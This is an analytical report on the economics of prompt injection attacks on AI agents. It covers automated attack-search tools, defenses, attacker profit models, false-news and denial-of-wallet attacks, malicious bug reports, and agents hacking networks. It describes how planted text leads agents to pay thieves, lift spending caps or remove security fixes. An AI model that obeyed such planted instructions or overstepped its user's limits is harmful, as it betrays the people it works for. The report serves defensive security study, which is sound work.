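ASPIRE takes the idea of coverage further by generating its own user tasks and malicious goals, whereas most attack tools start with fixed ones. It first studies the agent's tools to work out where a stranger could plant text and what harm the agent could do. One model then looks for new weaknesses while another follows up on promising ones. For each attack, the system writes both the planted text and an innocent request that leads the agent to read it. ASPIRE counts each distinct combination of harm, technique and place where the text was planted as one vulnerability, so repeating the same combination doesn't add to the total.

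A tester with a higher success rate can still find fewer vulnerabilities. Against an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the follow-up model alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 vulnerabilities, while the exploring model alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. ASPIRE, which uses both models, succeeded in 52.4% and found 96.

Defenses can also score differently on the two measures. He and colleagues ran ASPIRE against agents protected by PIGuard (a detector), MELON (which runs the agent twice) and Spotlighting (which marks outside text so the model can recognize it).

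| Defense | Attack success rate, AgentDojo | Attack success rate, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, by about a fifth, but ASPIRE still found 84 vulnerabilities, only 12 fewer than with no defense. MELON barely changed the success rate on AgentDojo, yet it left the fewest vulnerabilities overall. All six techniques that worked on the unprotected agent still worked in at least one case against each defense. None of the three defenses would do much to hinder an attacker who needs only one opening.

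These counts have limits too. ASPIRE writes new tests for each defense, so the second run may have missed some weaknesses by chance, and the drop from 96 to 84 doesn't mean that PIGuard fixed 12 particular ones. The count also gives every combination equal weight, although an unauthorised transfer matters more than an unwanted calendar entry, and it would change if the researchers used narrower categories.

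### Can success rates from different tests be compared?

ASPIRE's comparison with other attack tools is open to dispute. ASPIRE succeeded 52.4% of the time on AgentDojo, while three other tools tested on the same model succeeded less than 1% of the time. But two of those tools came from earlier papers and had to work with the benchmark's fixed user tasks, whereas ASPIRE could write user requests that suited its attacks. The gap therefore reflects this freedom as well as the quality of ASPIRE's attacks. The freedom is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but anyone estimating the risk from a stranger's email has to account for the fact that the stranger doesn't choose what the bookkeeper asks the agent to do.

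Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates have problems like this. They draw an analogy to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate on the new treatment wouldn't show that it was better, however many patients were in the trial, because the two figures measure different things.

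They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. First, the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, which requires specifying what counts as success, which goals the attacker has and what resources the attacker may use. Second, each test must measure its quantity accurately. An unreliable judge can make a test inaccurate, for example if a program counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. Their examples are jailbreaks, but the conditions also apply when comparing the success rate of a single attempt on one agent with that of the best of 800 attempts on another.

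In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) say that an attack's success rate may not be reproducible from one session to the next. They also advise testing a bank's chatbot with attacks about banking, because a success rate measured with unrelated prompts can be misleading.

Kaur accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, arguing that simple arithmetic can show which claims a benchmark supports. A few hundred tests without a failure are decent evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate. This argument is persuasive about sample size, but it doesn't settle Chouldechova and colleagues' objection, because measuring more precisely doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong quantity.

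Comparisons are most trustworthy when they change only the thing under study. The PIPETTE experiment did this fairly well by attacking every trained model in the same three ways on the same 40 tasks. A deployer could compare two products in the same way, by running one attacker against both with the same tasks and budget. If the attackers differ in cost per attempt as much as AutoPI and PIMiner do, it is fairer to set the budget in dollars than in attempts.

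### How long a result lasts

A test result describes one version of an agent. Once the developer changes the model or the deployer changes the tools, the 5,990 clean runs describe the previous version. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues say that testing has to be repeated, especially after a structural change to the application.

A change meant to improve security can create a new weakness. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user had pasted in. A firm that tested pasted text before that training, but only tool results afterwards, would have missed the problem.

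Tests go out of date too. In ASPIRE's tests, the attack tool VeriGrey succeeded in 67.8% of AgentDojo cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never exceeded 0.7% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two figures use slightly different measures of success, but that can't explain a gap of this size, so the newer model really is harder to attack with VeriGrey. ASPIRE's results on the same model show that it is still vulnerable to other attacks, so a developer who kept testing with VeriGrey could easily conclude, wrongly, that an agent was secure.

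Repeating the 20-million-run program after each of four updates a year would cost about $1.6 million annually at 2 cents a run. A cheaper option is a small retest that looks only for large changes. If an update raised the failure rate for one technique in one workflow to 1%, 299 runs would have a 95% chance of detecting it, at a cost of about $6. The chance of detecting a rise to 0.2% would be only 45%.

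Small retests can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether an update has made an agent worse, adds "inconclusive" as a third verdict alongside pass and fail. In its example, an agent has to succeed in at least 85% of runs. After 50 runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 78.9%, so the tester can't yet pass the agent and has to pay for more runs.

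## When does a cheap exploit become a profitable attack?

Even an agent that fails such tests may not be worth attacking. An attack on the invoice assistant is profitable only if it brings in more than the whole operation costs.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, writes an attacker's profit as the number of people reached, times the share who fall for the attack, times the average value taken from each, minus the attacker's costs. With the costs broken down, that becomes

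profit = N × s × G - S - D - F

- N is the number of victims the attacker reaches.
- s is the success rate, the share of those victims who lose money to the attacker.
- G is the net gain per success, after the bank has reversed some payments and helpers have taken their cut.
- S is the search cost.
- D is the cost of delivery, including any time spent choosing and researching victims.
- F is the expected penalty, or the chance of punishment times how much the attacker would pay to avoid it.

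In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley adds that attackers have to average their gains over every attack, including the failures. The success rate here is much lower than in laboratory tests because the failures include emails that a spam filter stopped and emails to firms without such an assistant.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a mass attacker emails a million firms. One firm in 1,000 uses the assistant, and one email in five gets past the spam filter. The assistant follows the instructions in one in 20 of the emails that reach it, sending $2,000 each time. That makes ten thefts, or one per 100,000 emails. The attacker keeps a quarter of the money, or $500 per theft. Each email costs a fifth of a cent to send. The attacker also faces a 1% chance of a punishment they would pay $100,000 to avoid.

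A targeted attacker instead picks one rich firm whose assistant can pay $200,000 at a time. They spend 60 hours, at $50 an hour, identifying the firm's suppliers and building a copy of its setup. The attack has a 10% chance of working, and the attacker again keeps a quarter. The chance of punishment is 3%, because the police take more interest in a large theft.

Both attackers pay $1,300 for the search, which is the earlier estimate for an agent running on the Qwen model hardened with SecPO. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

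| | Mass attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reached (N) | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Success rate (s) | 0.001% | 10% |
| Net gain per success (G) | $500 | $50,000 |
| Expected takings (N × s × G) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Search (S) | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Delivery and research (D) | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected penalty (F) | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Profit | $700 | -$2,300 |
| Profit if the search is free | $2,000 | -$1,000 |

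Eliminating the $1,300 search cost nearly triples the mass attacker's profit, but the success rate matters more. If better spam filters halved the success rate, the attacker would lose $500 even with free search. The $1,300 comes to only about an eighth of a cent per email, while each email earns half a cent on average.

Delivering an exploit can cost more than finding it. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they put a prompt injection in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the recipient asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it could show them a convincing phishing message. Sending such a transfer to a million customers would cost €20,000, and every transfer would come from a bank account that investigators could trace.

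Free search makes the biggest difference for products with few users. Suppose only 100 firms use an assistant and the attacker has a list of them. With the same spam filters and assistant behavior, 100 emails would produce one theft, worth $500. Nobody would pay $1,300 for an exploit to steal $500, but the attack might be worth trying if the search were free. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about software in general. Attackers have concentrated on popular programs because attacking a few thousand users wouldn't recover the cost of finding a flaw. As that cost falls, obscure programs may become worth attacking too.

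The targeted attacker in the table loses money even when the search is free. Whether they profit depends on how much of the stolen money they can keep and how much research the victim requires. Keeping half the money instead of a quarter would turn the $1,000 loss into a $4,000 profit. If they still kept a quarter but a language model did the research for a dollar, they would make about $2,000. A hold on payments to new accounts would stop both attacks.

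### Why mass and targeted attackers choose different victims

Herley's 2010 paper divides attacks by how their cost grows. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, barely rises with the number of victims, while a non-scalable attack takes some work on each victim.

His example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage work on each target reaches 386 people, while the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

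Personal attention raises the success rate, but not by nearly enough to make up for this. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker therefore has to choose victims with much more to steal. This works only if a few people hold most of the wealth and the attacker can identify them from outside. Most people don't have enough to steal to justify an hour of a criminal's time, which Herley thinks helps explain why so many neglect security without coming to harm.

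The spammer, by contrast, can't afford to pay people to personalise emails. The 350 million emails earned $0.000008 each on average. If personalising them had raised the success rate 4.5-fold, each would have earned another $0.000028. Personalisation would have been profitable only if it cost less than that per email, which is too little to pay a person to do it.

The small firm with the printer bill therefore attracts mainly mass attackers, and only if many other firms use the same assistant. A criminal willing to spend 60 hours on one firm will pick one with bigger bills.

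Carlini and colleagues argue that language models weaken this division because they can give every victim individual attention at low cost. They had models search for passwords and other secrets in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. One found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were passwords. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50, but it found about half as many, and roughly 30% of the items it flagged were wrong. The models could also answer questions that the tool couldn't, such as whether an executive was having an affair and might pay to keep it quiet.

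The mass attacker in the table could probably afford this kind of attention. Each email earns half a cent, so a 4.5-fold improvement would be worth up to 1.75 cents per email, and a cheap model can write a short message for much less. Knowing what to put in the message is harder. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the victim's computer and could read everything on it.

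Herley's 2016 paper also explains why it is hard to pick victims from outside. Suppose one firm in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the firms worth attacking as among the rest. A firm might say on its website that it uses AI, but it is unlikely to say that its assistant can pay new suppliers without approval.

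Getting the money out is harder still. Banks can reverse most transfers once somebody discovers the fraud, so thieves use money mules, people who receive the stolen money, often unwittingly, and pass it on in a form the bank can't recover. According to Herley, a mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

Suppose a model researched 1,000 rich firms for a dollar each and the attack worked on 10% of them. The attacker would then have to move $20 million in 100 transfers, which would take at least 50 money mules. A better exploit search would not help recruit them. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues more generally that when attackers automate one step, another usually becomes the limit, and that automating a step that was already cheap changes little.

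### When the victim's loss isn't the attacker's gain

In some attacks, the amount of money the agent mishandles is almost unrelated to what the attacker earns. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested agents that read the news and trade shares. They planted false news instead of instructions, so the agent did what its owner had asked but acted on false information. On 15 US stocks, the false reports changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for conventional prompt injections. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, but the five strongest attacks also changed GPT-5's decisions 45% of the time.

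Writing a false report with a language model costs less than a cent, and posting it costs almost nothing. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading at real prices, giving each agent $20,000 to trade with, half of it borrowed. Each false report that favored buying led the agent to place orders worth about $16,000. One post can reach every agent that reads the same news feed, so it could lead 1,000 such agents to place about $16 million of orders.

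None of that money goes to whoever wrote the post. The agent buys real shares at roughly the market price, and its owner keeps them. To profit, the attacker would have to buy shares first and sell them after the agents' orders had pushed up the price. That requires capital, a brokerage account and the ability to trade quickly. Wang and Saxena assumed that their attacker had none of these.

One estimate, based on a rough model of how orders move prices in thinly traded shares, is that a better-funded attacker might make about $10 per agent. The figure would be lower for the larger companies in the simulation. At $10 each, the attacker would need 1,000 agents to act at once to make $10,000 before trading costs. The broker would also have a record of someone buying just before the false report appeared.

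The victims' results also show that the attacker controlled what the agents did but not whether their owners gained or lost money, which depended on the market. After repeated false good news, the average account finished $1,309 ahead of an unattacked account, mainly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false bad news cost the average account $309.

A dishonest customer can profit much more easily, because the gain arrives as a refund or a free upgrade. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models on 100 direct prompt injections, messages in which customers try to talk a company's chatbot into concessions that its rules forbid. The messages covered ten kinds of business, and two models graded the replies.

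The attacks worked about 56% of the time on airline support and 28% on hotel front desks, but only 2% to 6% in the safest settings, which included second-hand marketplaces. After adjusting for the type of business and the grader, Zhang found success rates from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models weren't always safer, since attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.5% against GPT-4o.

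In Zhang's test, chatbots gave in 56% of the time, but they had no tools to issue anything and the test covered only their first replies, so the figure doesn't show how often a customer would get the money. If an airline's chatbot could issue a $300 refund and agreed at that rate, each attempt would bring in $168 on average, with almost no search or delivery cost and no need for mules. The main deterrent would be the expected penalty, since the airline knows who the customer is and can cancel the refund or close the account.

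Denial-of-wallet attacks bring the attacker no money at all. They run up the victim's bill for model calls. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied an attacker who controls a service that the agent already uses, such as a document search. The service returns a page full of padding and mentions that there are more results on the next page. When the agent asks for that page, it still has the first one in its context, so the victim pays to process the first page again. If every page adds T tokens and the agent makes N model calls, the padding adds

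T × N(N - 1) / 2

tokens to the bill. With pages of 1,000 tokens, ten calls add 45,000 tokens and 20 calls add 190,000.

The 69 attack sessions with price data cost the victim 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. Nine normal sessions cost no more than 2.5 cents each, but they involved a different task, so the comparison isn't exact. In a separate test where attacked and normal sessions both ran for four turns, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%. Most of the added cost in the longer sessions therefore probably came from making the agent run for more turns.

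*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that usually lets the agent finish its task correctly, so the user may not notice anything until the bill arrives. In the most extreme case in the paper's simulator, the attack raised the model's average output from 87 to 57,255 tokens per request. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that raises the cost of the output from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents per request.

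At 82 cents a session, an attacker would have to disrupt about 12,000 sessions to cost a company $10,000, and would receive none of that money. A competitor or an extortionist might still do this, but an ordinary thief would not. Zhang, Xia and colleagues don't estimate how many people would have a reason to try. A spending limit is a simple defense, since 51 of the 69 attack sessions cost more than ten cents. Few developers seem to have added one to their tools. The researchers read the full code of 95 public projects that connect agents to tools, and only one limited cost.

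### What criminals have done so far

Criminals already use prompt injection, but mostly to get past security software. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a September 2025 email that posed as a Booking.com invoice. Hidden text told any language model reading it to classify the message as harmless. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (June 2026) wrote that almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, had been seeing were attacks on AI security tools.

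These attacks depend on fooling a person, and the injection only helps the email reach that person. In the mass attack above, one email in five got past the spam filter. If hidden text raised that to two in five, the attacker's revenue would double.

Attacks on agents that can act are now appearing too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. No bank can reverse such payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to target agents.

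The closest match to the invoice assistant came on 22 October 2026, when Sublime Security saw a fraud campaign aimed mainly at companies' financial controllers. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes fake invoices for about $88,000, sent with forged email threads and an expiring 10% discount. The emails also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that read them. These instructions show that the attackers thought agents were worth targeting, but not that any agent obeyed.

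Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), the broadest survey, searched an archive of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month for prompt injections. Many were pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. The malicious ones were mostly crude, and many seemed to be experiments by individual website owners. The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The survey skipped most social media and searched for familiar phrases, so it would have missed better-disguised attacks.

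None of these counts measures stolen money. There appears to be no reliable public figure for losses from hijacked agents, so nobody can confidently compare the real success rate or average gain with the table's assumptions.

PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed policies set by the user and lifted spending caps. If models are this easy to mislead, known thefts must be rare for some other reason.

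One likely explanation is that few agents have been able to do anything valuable. Google notes that even compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably, and expects this to change as they become more capable. Companies are also giving agents more authority. Wang and Saxena note that the brokerage Robinhood now lets customers connect AI agents that trade on their behalf. Wider adoption would also raise profits. If one firm in 100 used the invoice assistant, instead of one in 1,000, the mass attacker would take $50,000 instead of $5,000 with the same exploit.

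Ordinary security also stops some attacks. In an example from Sublime Security, an attacker hid text from a legitimate newsletter in a malicious email to make it look harmless. The company's software still caught it because of other signs, including suspicious links, urgent language and a first-time sender. An email that hijacks the assistant perfectly in a test would have to get past the same checks. Repeating an attack also gives security companies more chances to recognise and block it for all their customers.

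Older frauds also still work. A financial controller who is fooled by an $88,000 invoice will pay it with no agent involved. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a study of why most internet users escape harm, argues that a mass attack has to be profitable on average, not just in the cases where it works. By that standard, criminals have little reason to replace a fraud that already makes money. But adding a few lines of hidden text to it costs almost nothing, which may be why the October campaign targeted both people and agents.

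Under-reporting could also explain part of the gap, but it is the hardest explanation to test. A firm whose assistant paid a thief might see only a payment to the wrong account and record it as ordinary invoice fraud. Even if the firm found the white text in the email, it might prefer not to tell its customers. Banks could better estimate how common these thefts are by asking every business that reports a fraudulent transfer whether a person or an AI agent set up the payment.

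## How does fixing an agent differ from fixing ordinary software?

An exploit earns money only until someone fixes the weakness behind it. Cheap searches help both defenders and criminals find weaknesses, but a firm becomes safer only if someone acts on what the defenders find. Some fixes to the invoice assistant involve ordinary software, such as the program that sends its payments. Others require changing the language model, which works quite differently.

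### Patches and retraining

Suppose a bug in the payment program lets anyone skip the approval step by formatting an account number oddly. A programmer corrects the faulty lines and releases a patch. Once a firm installs the patch, the trick fails every time, however often an attacker tries it. Until then, the firm remains vulnerable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

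When the weakness is in the model, there are no faulty lines of code to correct, and adversarial training only makes the model less likely to obey such attacks. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of forbidden requests for help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share not refused fell nearly fivefold, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12. OpenAI also retests the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which is sensible because later training can undo an earlier repair.

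Retraining has one big advantage when the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can switch all users to the new version at once, except those who have chosen to stay on an old one, and the bookkeeper doesn't have to install anything.

To compare the two, imagine 1,000 firms whose assistants all have a weakness that one malicious email in 20 can exploit. In one case the weakness is in ordinary code, and 320 firms install a perfect patch within two weeks. In the other it is in a hosted model, and retraining cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5% for everyone. If attempts are independent, the expected number of firms robbed is:

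| Emails sent to each firm | No repair | Patch, installed by 320 firms | Retrained hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 34 | 5 |
| 100 | 994 | 676 | 394 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 680 | 993 |

Retraining works far better than the patch against an attacker who sends each firm one email, but less well against one who sends a thousand. The patch's column falls to zero once all the firms have installed it, while the retrained model's column never reaches zero.

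Murphy and Stone, drawing on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, point out that any fixed program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities, so a defender who spends enough could in principle find them all. They add that real programs keep changing and that fixes can introduce new bugs. A defender can't work through a model's vulnerabilities in the same way, because an attacker can reword an email endlessly. When a deployer has a choice, it is therefore better to fix the software around the model, for example by adding a hold on payments to new accounts.

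Developers can change filters more quickly than models because, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, updating a filter requires no retraining. A filter is therefore a reasonable stopgap while the developer prepares a new model, although an adaptive attacker will probably get past it.

### Attacks that transfer, and models that nobody updates

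An attack that works on one model often works on others. PIMiner's strategies often worked on three models that it hadn't trained against, but almost never on Claude Opus 4.5. PIMiner wrote new text for each scenario, so its techniques transferred rather than its exact wording. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning on a single model have often done worse on a different one. On this evidence, transfer is a serious problem for weakly protected models but a much smaller one for a well-hardened model.

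When two ordinary programs have the same flaw, they often share the code that causes it. One programmer can correct that code for both, and users then have to install the new version. When the same malicious email causes the same failure in two models, there is no shared code to correct, so each developer has to retrain its own model.

This also makes it harder to warn the right people. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the problem for general-purpose hacking agents. Someone who writes an exploit for a single product can tell its maker and keep quiet until a patch is out, but someone who builds a tool that attacks whatever its user points it at has no single vendor to tell. Someone who discovers a transferable injection technique has much the same problem, because they could write to the big developers but not to every firm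 that has downloaded an open model.

Attacks that transfer between models can help defenders too. Chen and colleagues' attacks on Llama helped to harden Qwen, so publishing a collection of attacks gives every developer examples to use in repairing their models. It also gives criminals techniques to try on any model whose owner hasn't made those repairs.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that developers have no effective way to update the safeguards of an open-weight model after release. They worry mainly about criminals who run such a model themselves and remove its safeguards with a little extra training. An honest firm is better off, since it can download a newer version, but somebody has to notice that one exists, check that it still works with the firm's tools, and install it. A self-hosted model thus has the drawbacks of both kinds of repair, because the firm has to install the update and the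 update only lowers the probability that an attack succeeds.

If 300 of the 1,000 firms in the table hosted their own copy of the model and never updated it, an attacker who sent one email to each firm would rob about 18 of them after the retraining instead of five, and about 15 of the 18 would be self-hosters. Attackers could also rehearse unseen on an identical copy for years. A developer that hosts its model itself can at least watch for people practising attacks on it and close their accounts.

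### How cheaply agents break ordinary software

The invoice assistant runs inside ordinary software, so an attacker might not need to fool the model. Someone who breaks into the payment program could add their own account to the approved list. Agents have themselves become good at this kind of break-in, and two studies have measured what it costs to use them as attackers.

In December 2025, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a study of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. According to CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security*, the team used a GPT-5 agent to scan 2,849 recent contracts for about $3,476, or $1.22 each. The agent found two unreported flaws, at a cost of $1,738 per vulnerable contract. Exploiting both in simulation brought in $3,694, an average profit of $109 per vulnerable contract after scanning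 costs.

The estimated cost per vulnerable contract is very uncertain because it is based on only two finds. Its 95% confidence interval is about $480 to $14,000. The estimate is also a year old, and the tokens agents used per successful exploit had fallen by more than 70% in the six months before the study.

A thief with no particular target has to scan about 1,400 contracts to find one victim, which costs $1,738. A developer checking their own contract pays $1.22 to run the same scan once. Finding a vulnerability is therefore much cheaper for the defender here, although one clean scan doesn't prove that a contract is safe.

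A known flaw can still be hard to repair. In one of the two contracts, the developers had left the word "view" out of a function that was only supposed to report balances. The omission let anyone inflate their own balance by calling the function repeatedly, then sell the tokens. Adding the word would have been easy before launch, but developers usually can't edit a contract once it is on the blockchain. Anthropic instead worked with a security group and a friendly hacker, who emptied the contract before a thief could and returned the money to its owners.

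The other study is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, follows many standard security practices and has no intentional way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

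GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so the price of a successful attack doesn't have to cover any failed ones. A firm that installs updates within two weeks is better organised than most, yet in that time the model could finish 21 such attacks one after another. Patching quickly might not stop it either, because no firm can install a patch for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI found both Astra models did original research and built their own tools.

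A real attack would probably cost more. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. No security team was watching the network, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

### Firms that patch slowly

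Many firms, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", have got away with poor security because nobody skilled bothered to attack them. In the UK figures they cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been fairly sensible. An attack used to need a person at many of its steps, there were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable firms, and the threat of prison deterred some of those attackers. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, calls this "attacker scarcity". A 50-person software company faces little risk of an expert break-in because the experts have better targets.

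Agents weaken that protection by doing the skilled work. Suppose a thief would make $1,000 on average from breaking into the firm with the printer bill. If the job takes 60 hours of skilled labor at $50 an hour, it costs $3,000 and isn't worth doing. At $168, it would be worth doing, provided the thief could get the money out.

Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to develop exploits sooner. A patch makes this easier, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the programmers fixed, and then attack firms that haven't installed the patch. Slow firms would therefore have to become faster than today's best defenders. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after AISI's result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told IT teams to patch within hours and expose less to the internet.

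Closing the hole an intruder used may not be enough. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model saved time and money by building on the progress another model had made in an earlier attack on the same system. If a firm overlooks something the first intruder left behind, the next attack could be cheaper.

Recent British evidence fits the argument. At the start of November 2026, officials had not yet seen attacks rise along with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). That suggests attackers are mostly using flaws that firms could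 already have fixed. The evidence doesn't show how many of the victims were small firms that attackers used to ignore.

Such firms can avoid some of this work by renting a hosted assistant. The provider has a full-time security team that repairs the model, so the firm needs no patching policy of its own for those repairs. The firm still has to look after whatever it has connected to the assistant, such as an old accounting program on a back-office computer.

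*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a more ambitious idea called "continuous discovery/continuous repair". Software companies would have AI find and fix flaws before release, and customers might eventually patch programs themselves without waiting for the maker. The essay presents this as speculation, with no clear answer on who would be liable if a customer's own patch broke something.

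### Sorting true reports from false ones

Before anyone can fix a flaw, someone has to check whether it is real. Happe and colleagues give the example of cURL, a free networking tool that runs on billions of devices. The project had a bug-bounty program that paid people for reporting security flaws. For years about 15% of reports were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5%, while the number of reports rose to a record, many of them obviously made up by language models. In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

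If each report takes an hour to check and an hour costs $50, finding a valid report cost about $333 at the old rate and costs $1,000 at the new one. Sending a false report takes a few seconds.

The reports then improved, and by May 2026 cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, was "spending multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports". Developers of the Firefox browser made 423 security fixes in April 2026, about 20 times the 2025 monthly average, after using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Good reports take more work than bad ones because somebody has to write, test and release a fix for each. Users then have to install the fixes, and NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warns organisations to get ready for a flood of them.

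Letting an agent write the fixes adds a risk, because a repair agent is open to prompt injection too. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, sent 51 malicious reports to a repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, using copies of five well-known software projects. The agent wrote the change the attacker wanted in 46 cases. Fourteen of the reports complained about an earlier security fix, and the agent removed the fix in 13 of those cases.

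Writing a malicious report cost about $0.0003, while running the repair agent on it cost $0.87, roughly 2,900 times as much. Happe and colleagues, two of whom worked on the experiment, later cited the result as evidence that attacking costs three orders of magnitude less than defending.

That description is misleading because the 87 cents pays for the agent to work on any report, honest or not, rather than for defense. The best filter in the experiment cost only $0.0027 per report, about nine times as much as the attack, so a project could screen 10,000 reports for $27. But the filter caught only 24 of the 51. Adding an automated code review raised the total to 35, but only if a person read the reviewer's comments, including those it had marked as low-confidence. If that takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, each check costs $10, more than 30,000 times the price of the malicious report. The gap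 may therefore be even wider than three orders of magnitude, mainly because of the cost of a person's time. The attacker's figure also omits some costs, such as the fake accounts needed to send reports in bulk.

Reports of hijacked agents should be easier to check than reports of flaws in code. If someone sends the maker of the invoice assistant an email that supposedly makes it pay a thief, the maker can put the email in a test mailbox and see whether money leaves a fake account. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs, which cost about $1.20 at 2 cents each. Confirming the repair takes longer, because showing with 95% confidence that retraining has brought the success rate below 0.5% requires 598 runs in which the attack never succeeds. Those runs cost about $12 and test only that one email.

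## Who gains when both sides automate the search?

The company that makes the invoice assistant and a thief who wants to rob its customers can both use a search tool that costs a few dollars. But the thief needs only one weakness that the company has missed, while the company has to find them all. Researchers studied this contest long before language models existed, and their answers depend mainly on how many weaknesses there are and whether the defender can really fix them.

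### One flaw against all of them

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), made the classic case for the attacker. He imagined Paddy, who wants to break into the British Army's computers, and Brian, who has to stop him. The software they both study has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to run into any particular one. Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian has ten million hours a year and finds about 10,000. That is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that Paddy's bug isn't among them. (Anderson's own figures are 100,000 bugs and 10%, apparently a slip, since ten million hours is 1% of a billion. The correction strengthens his argument.)

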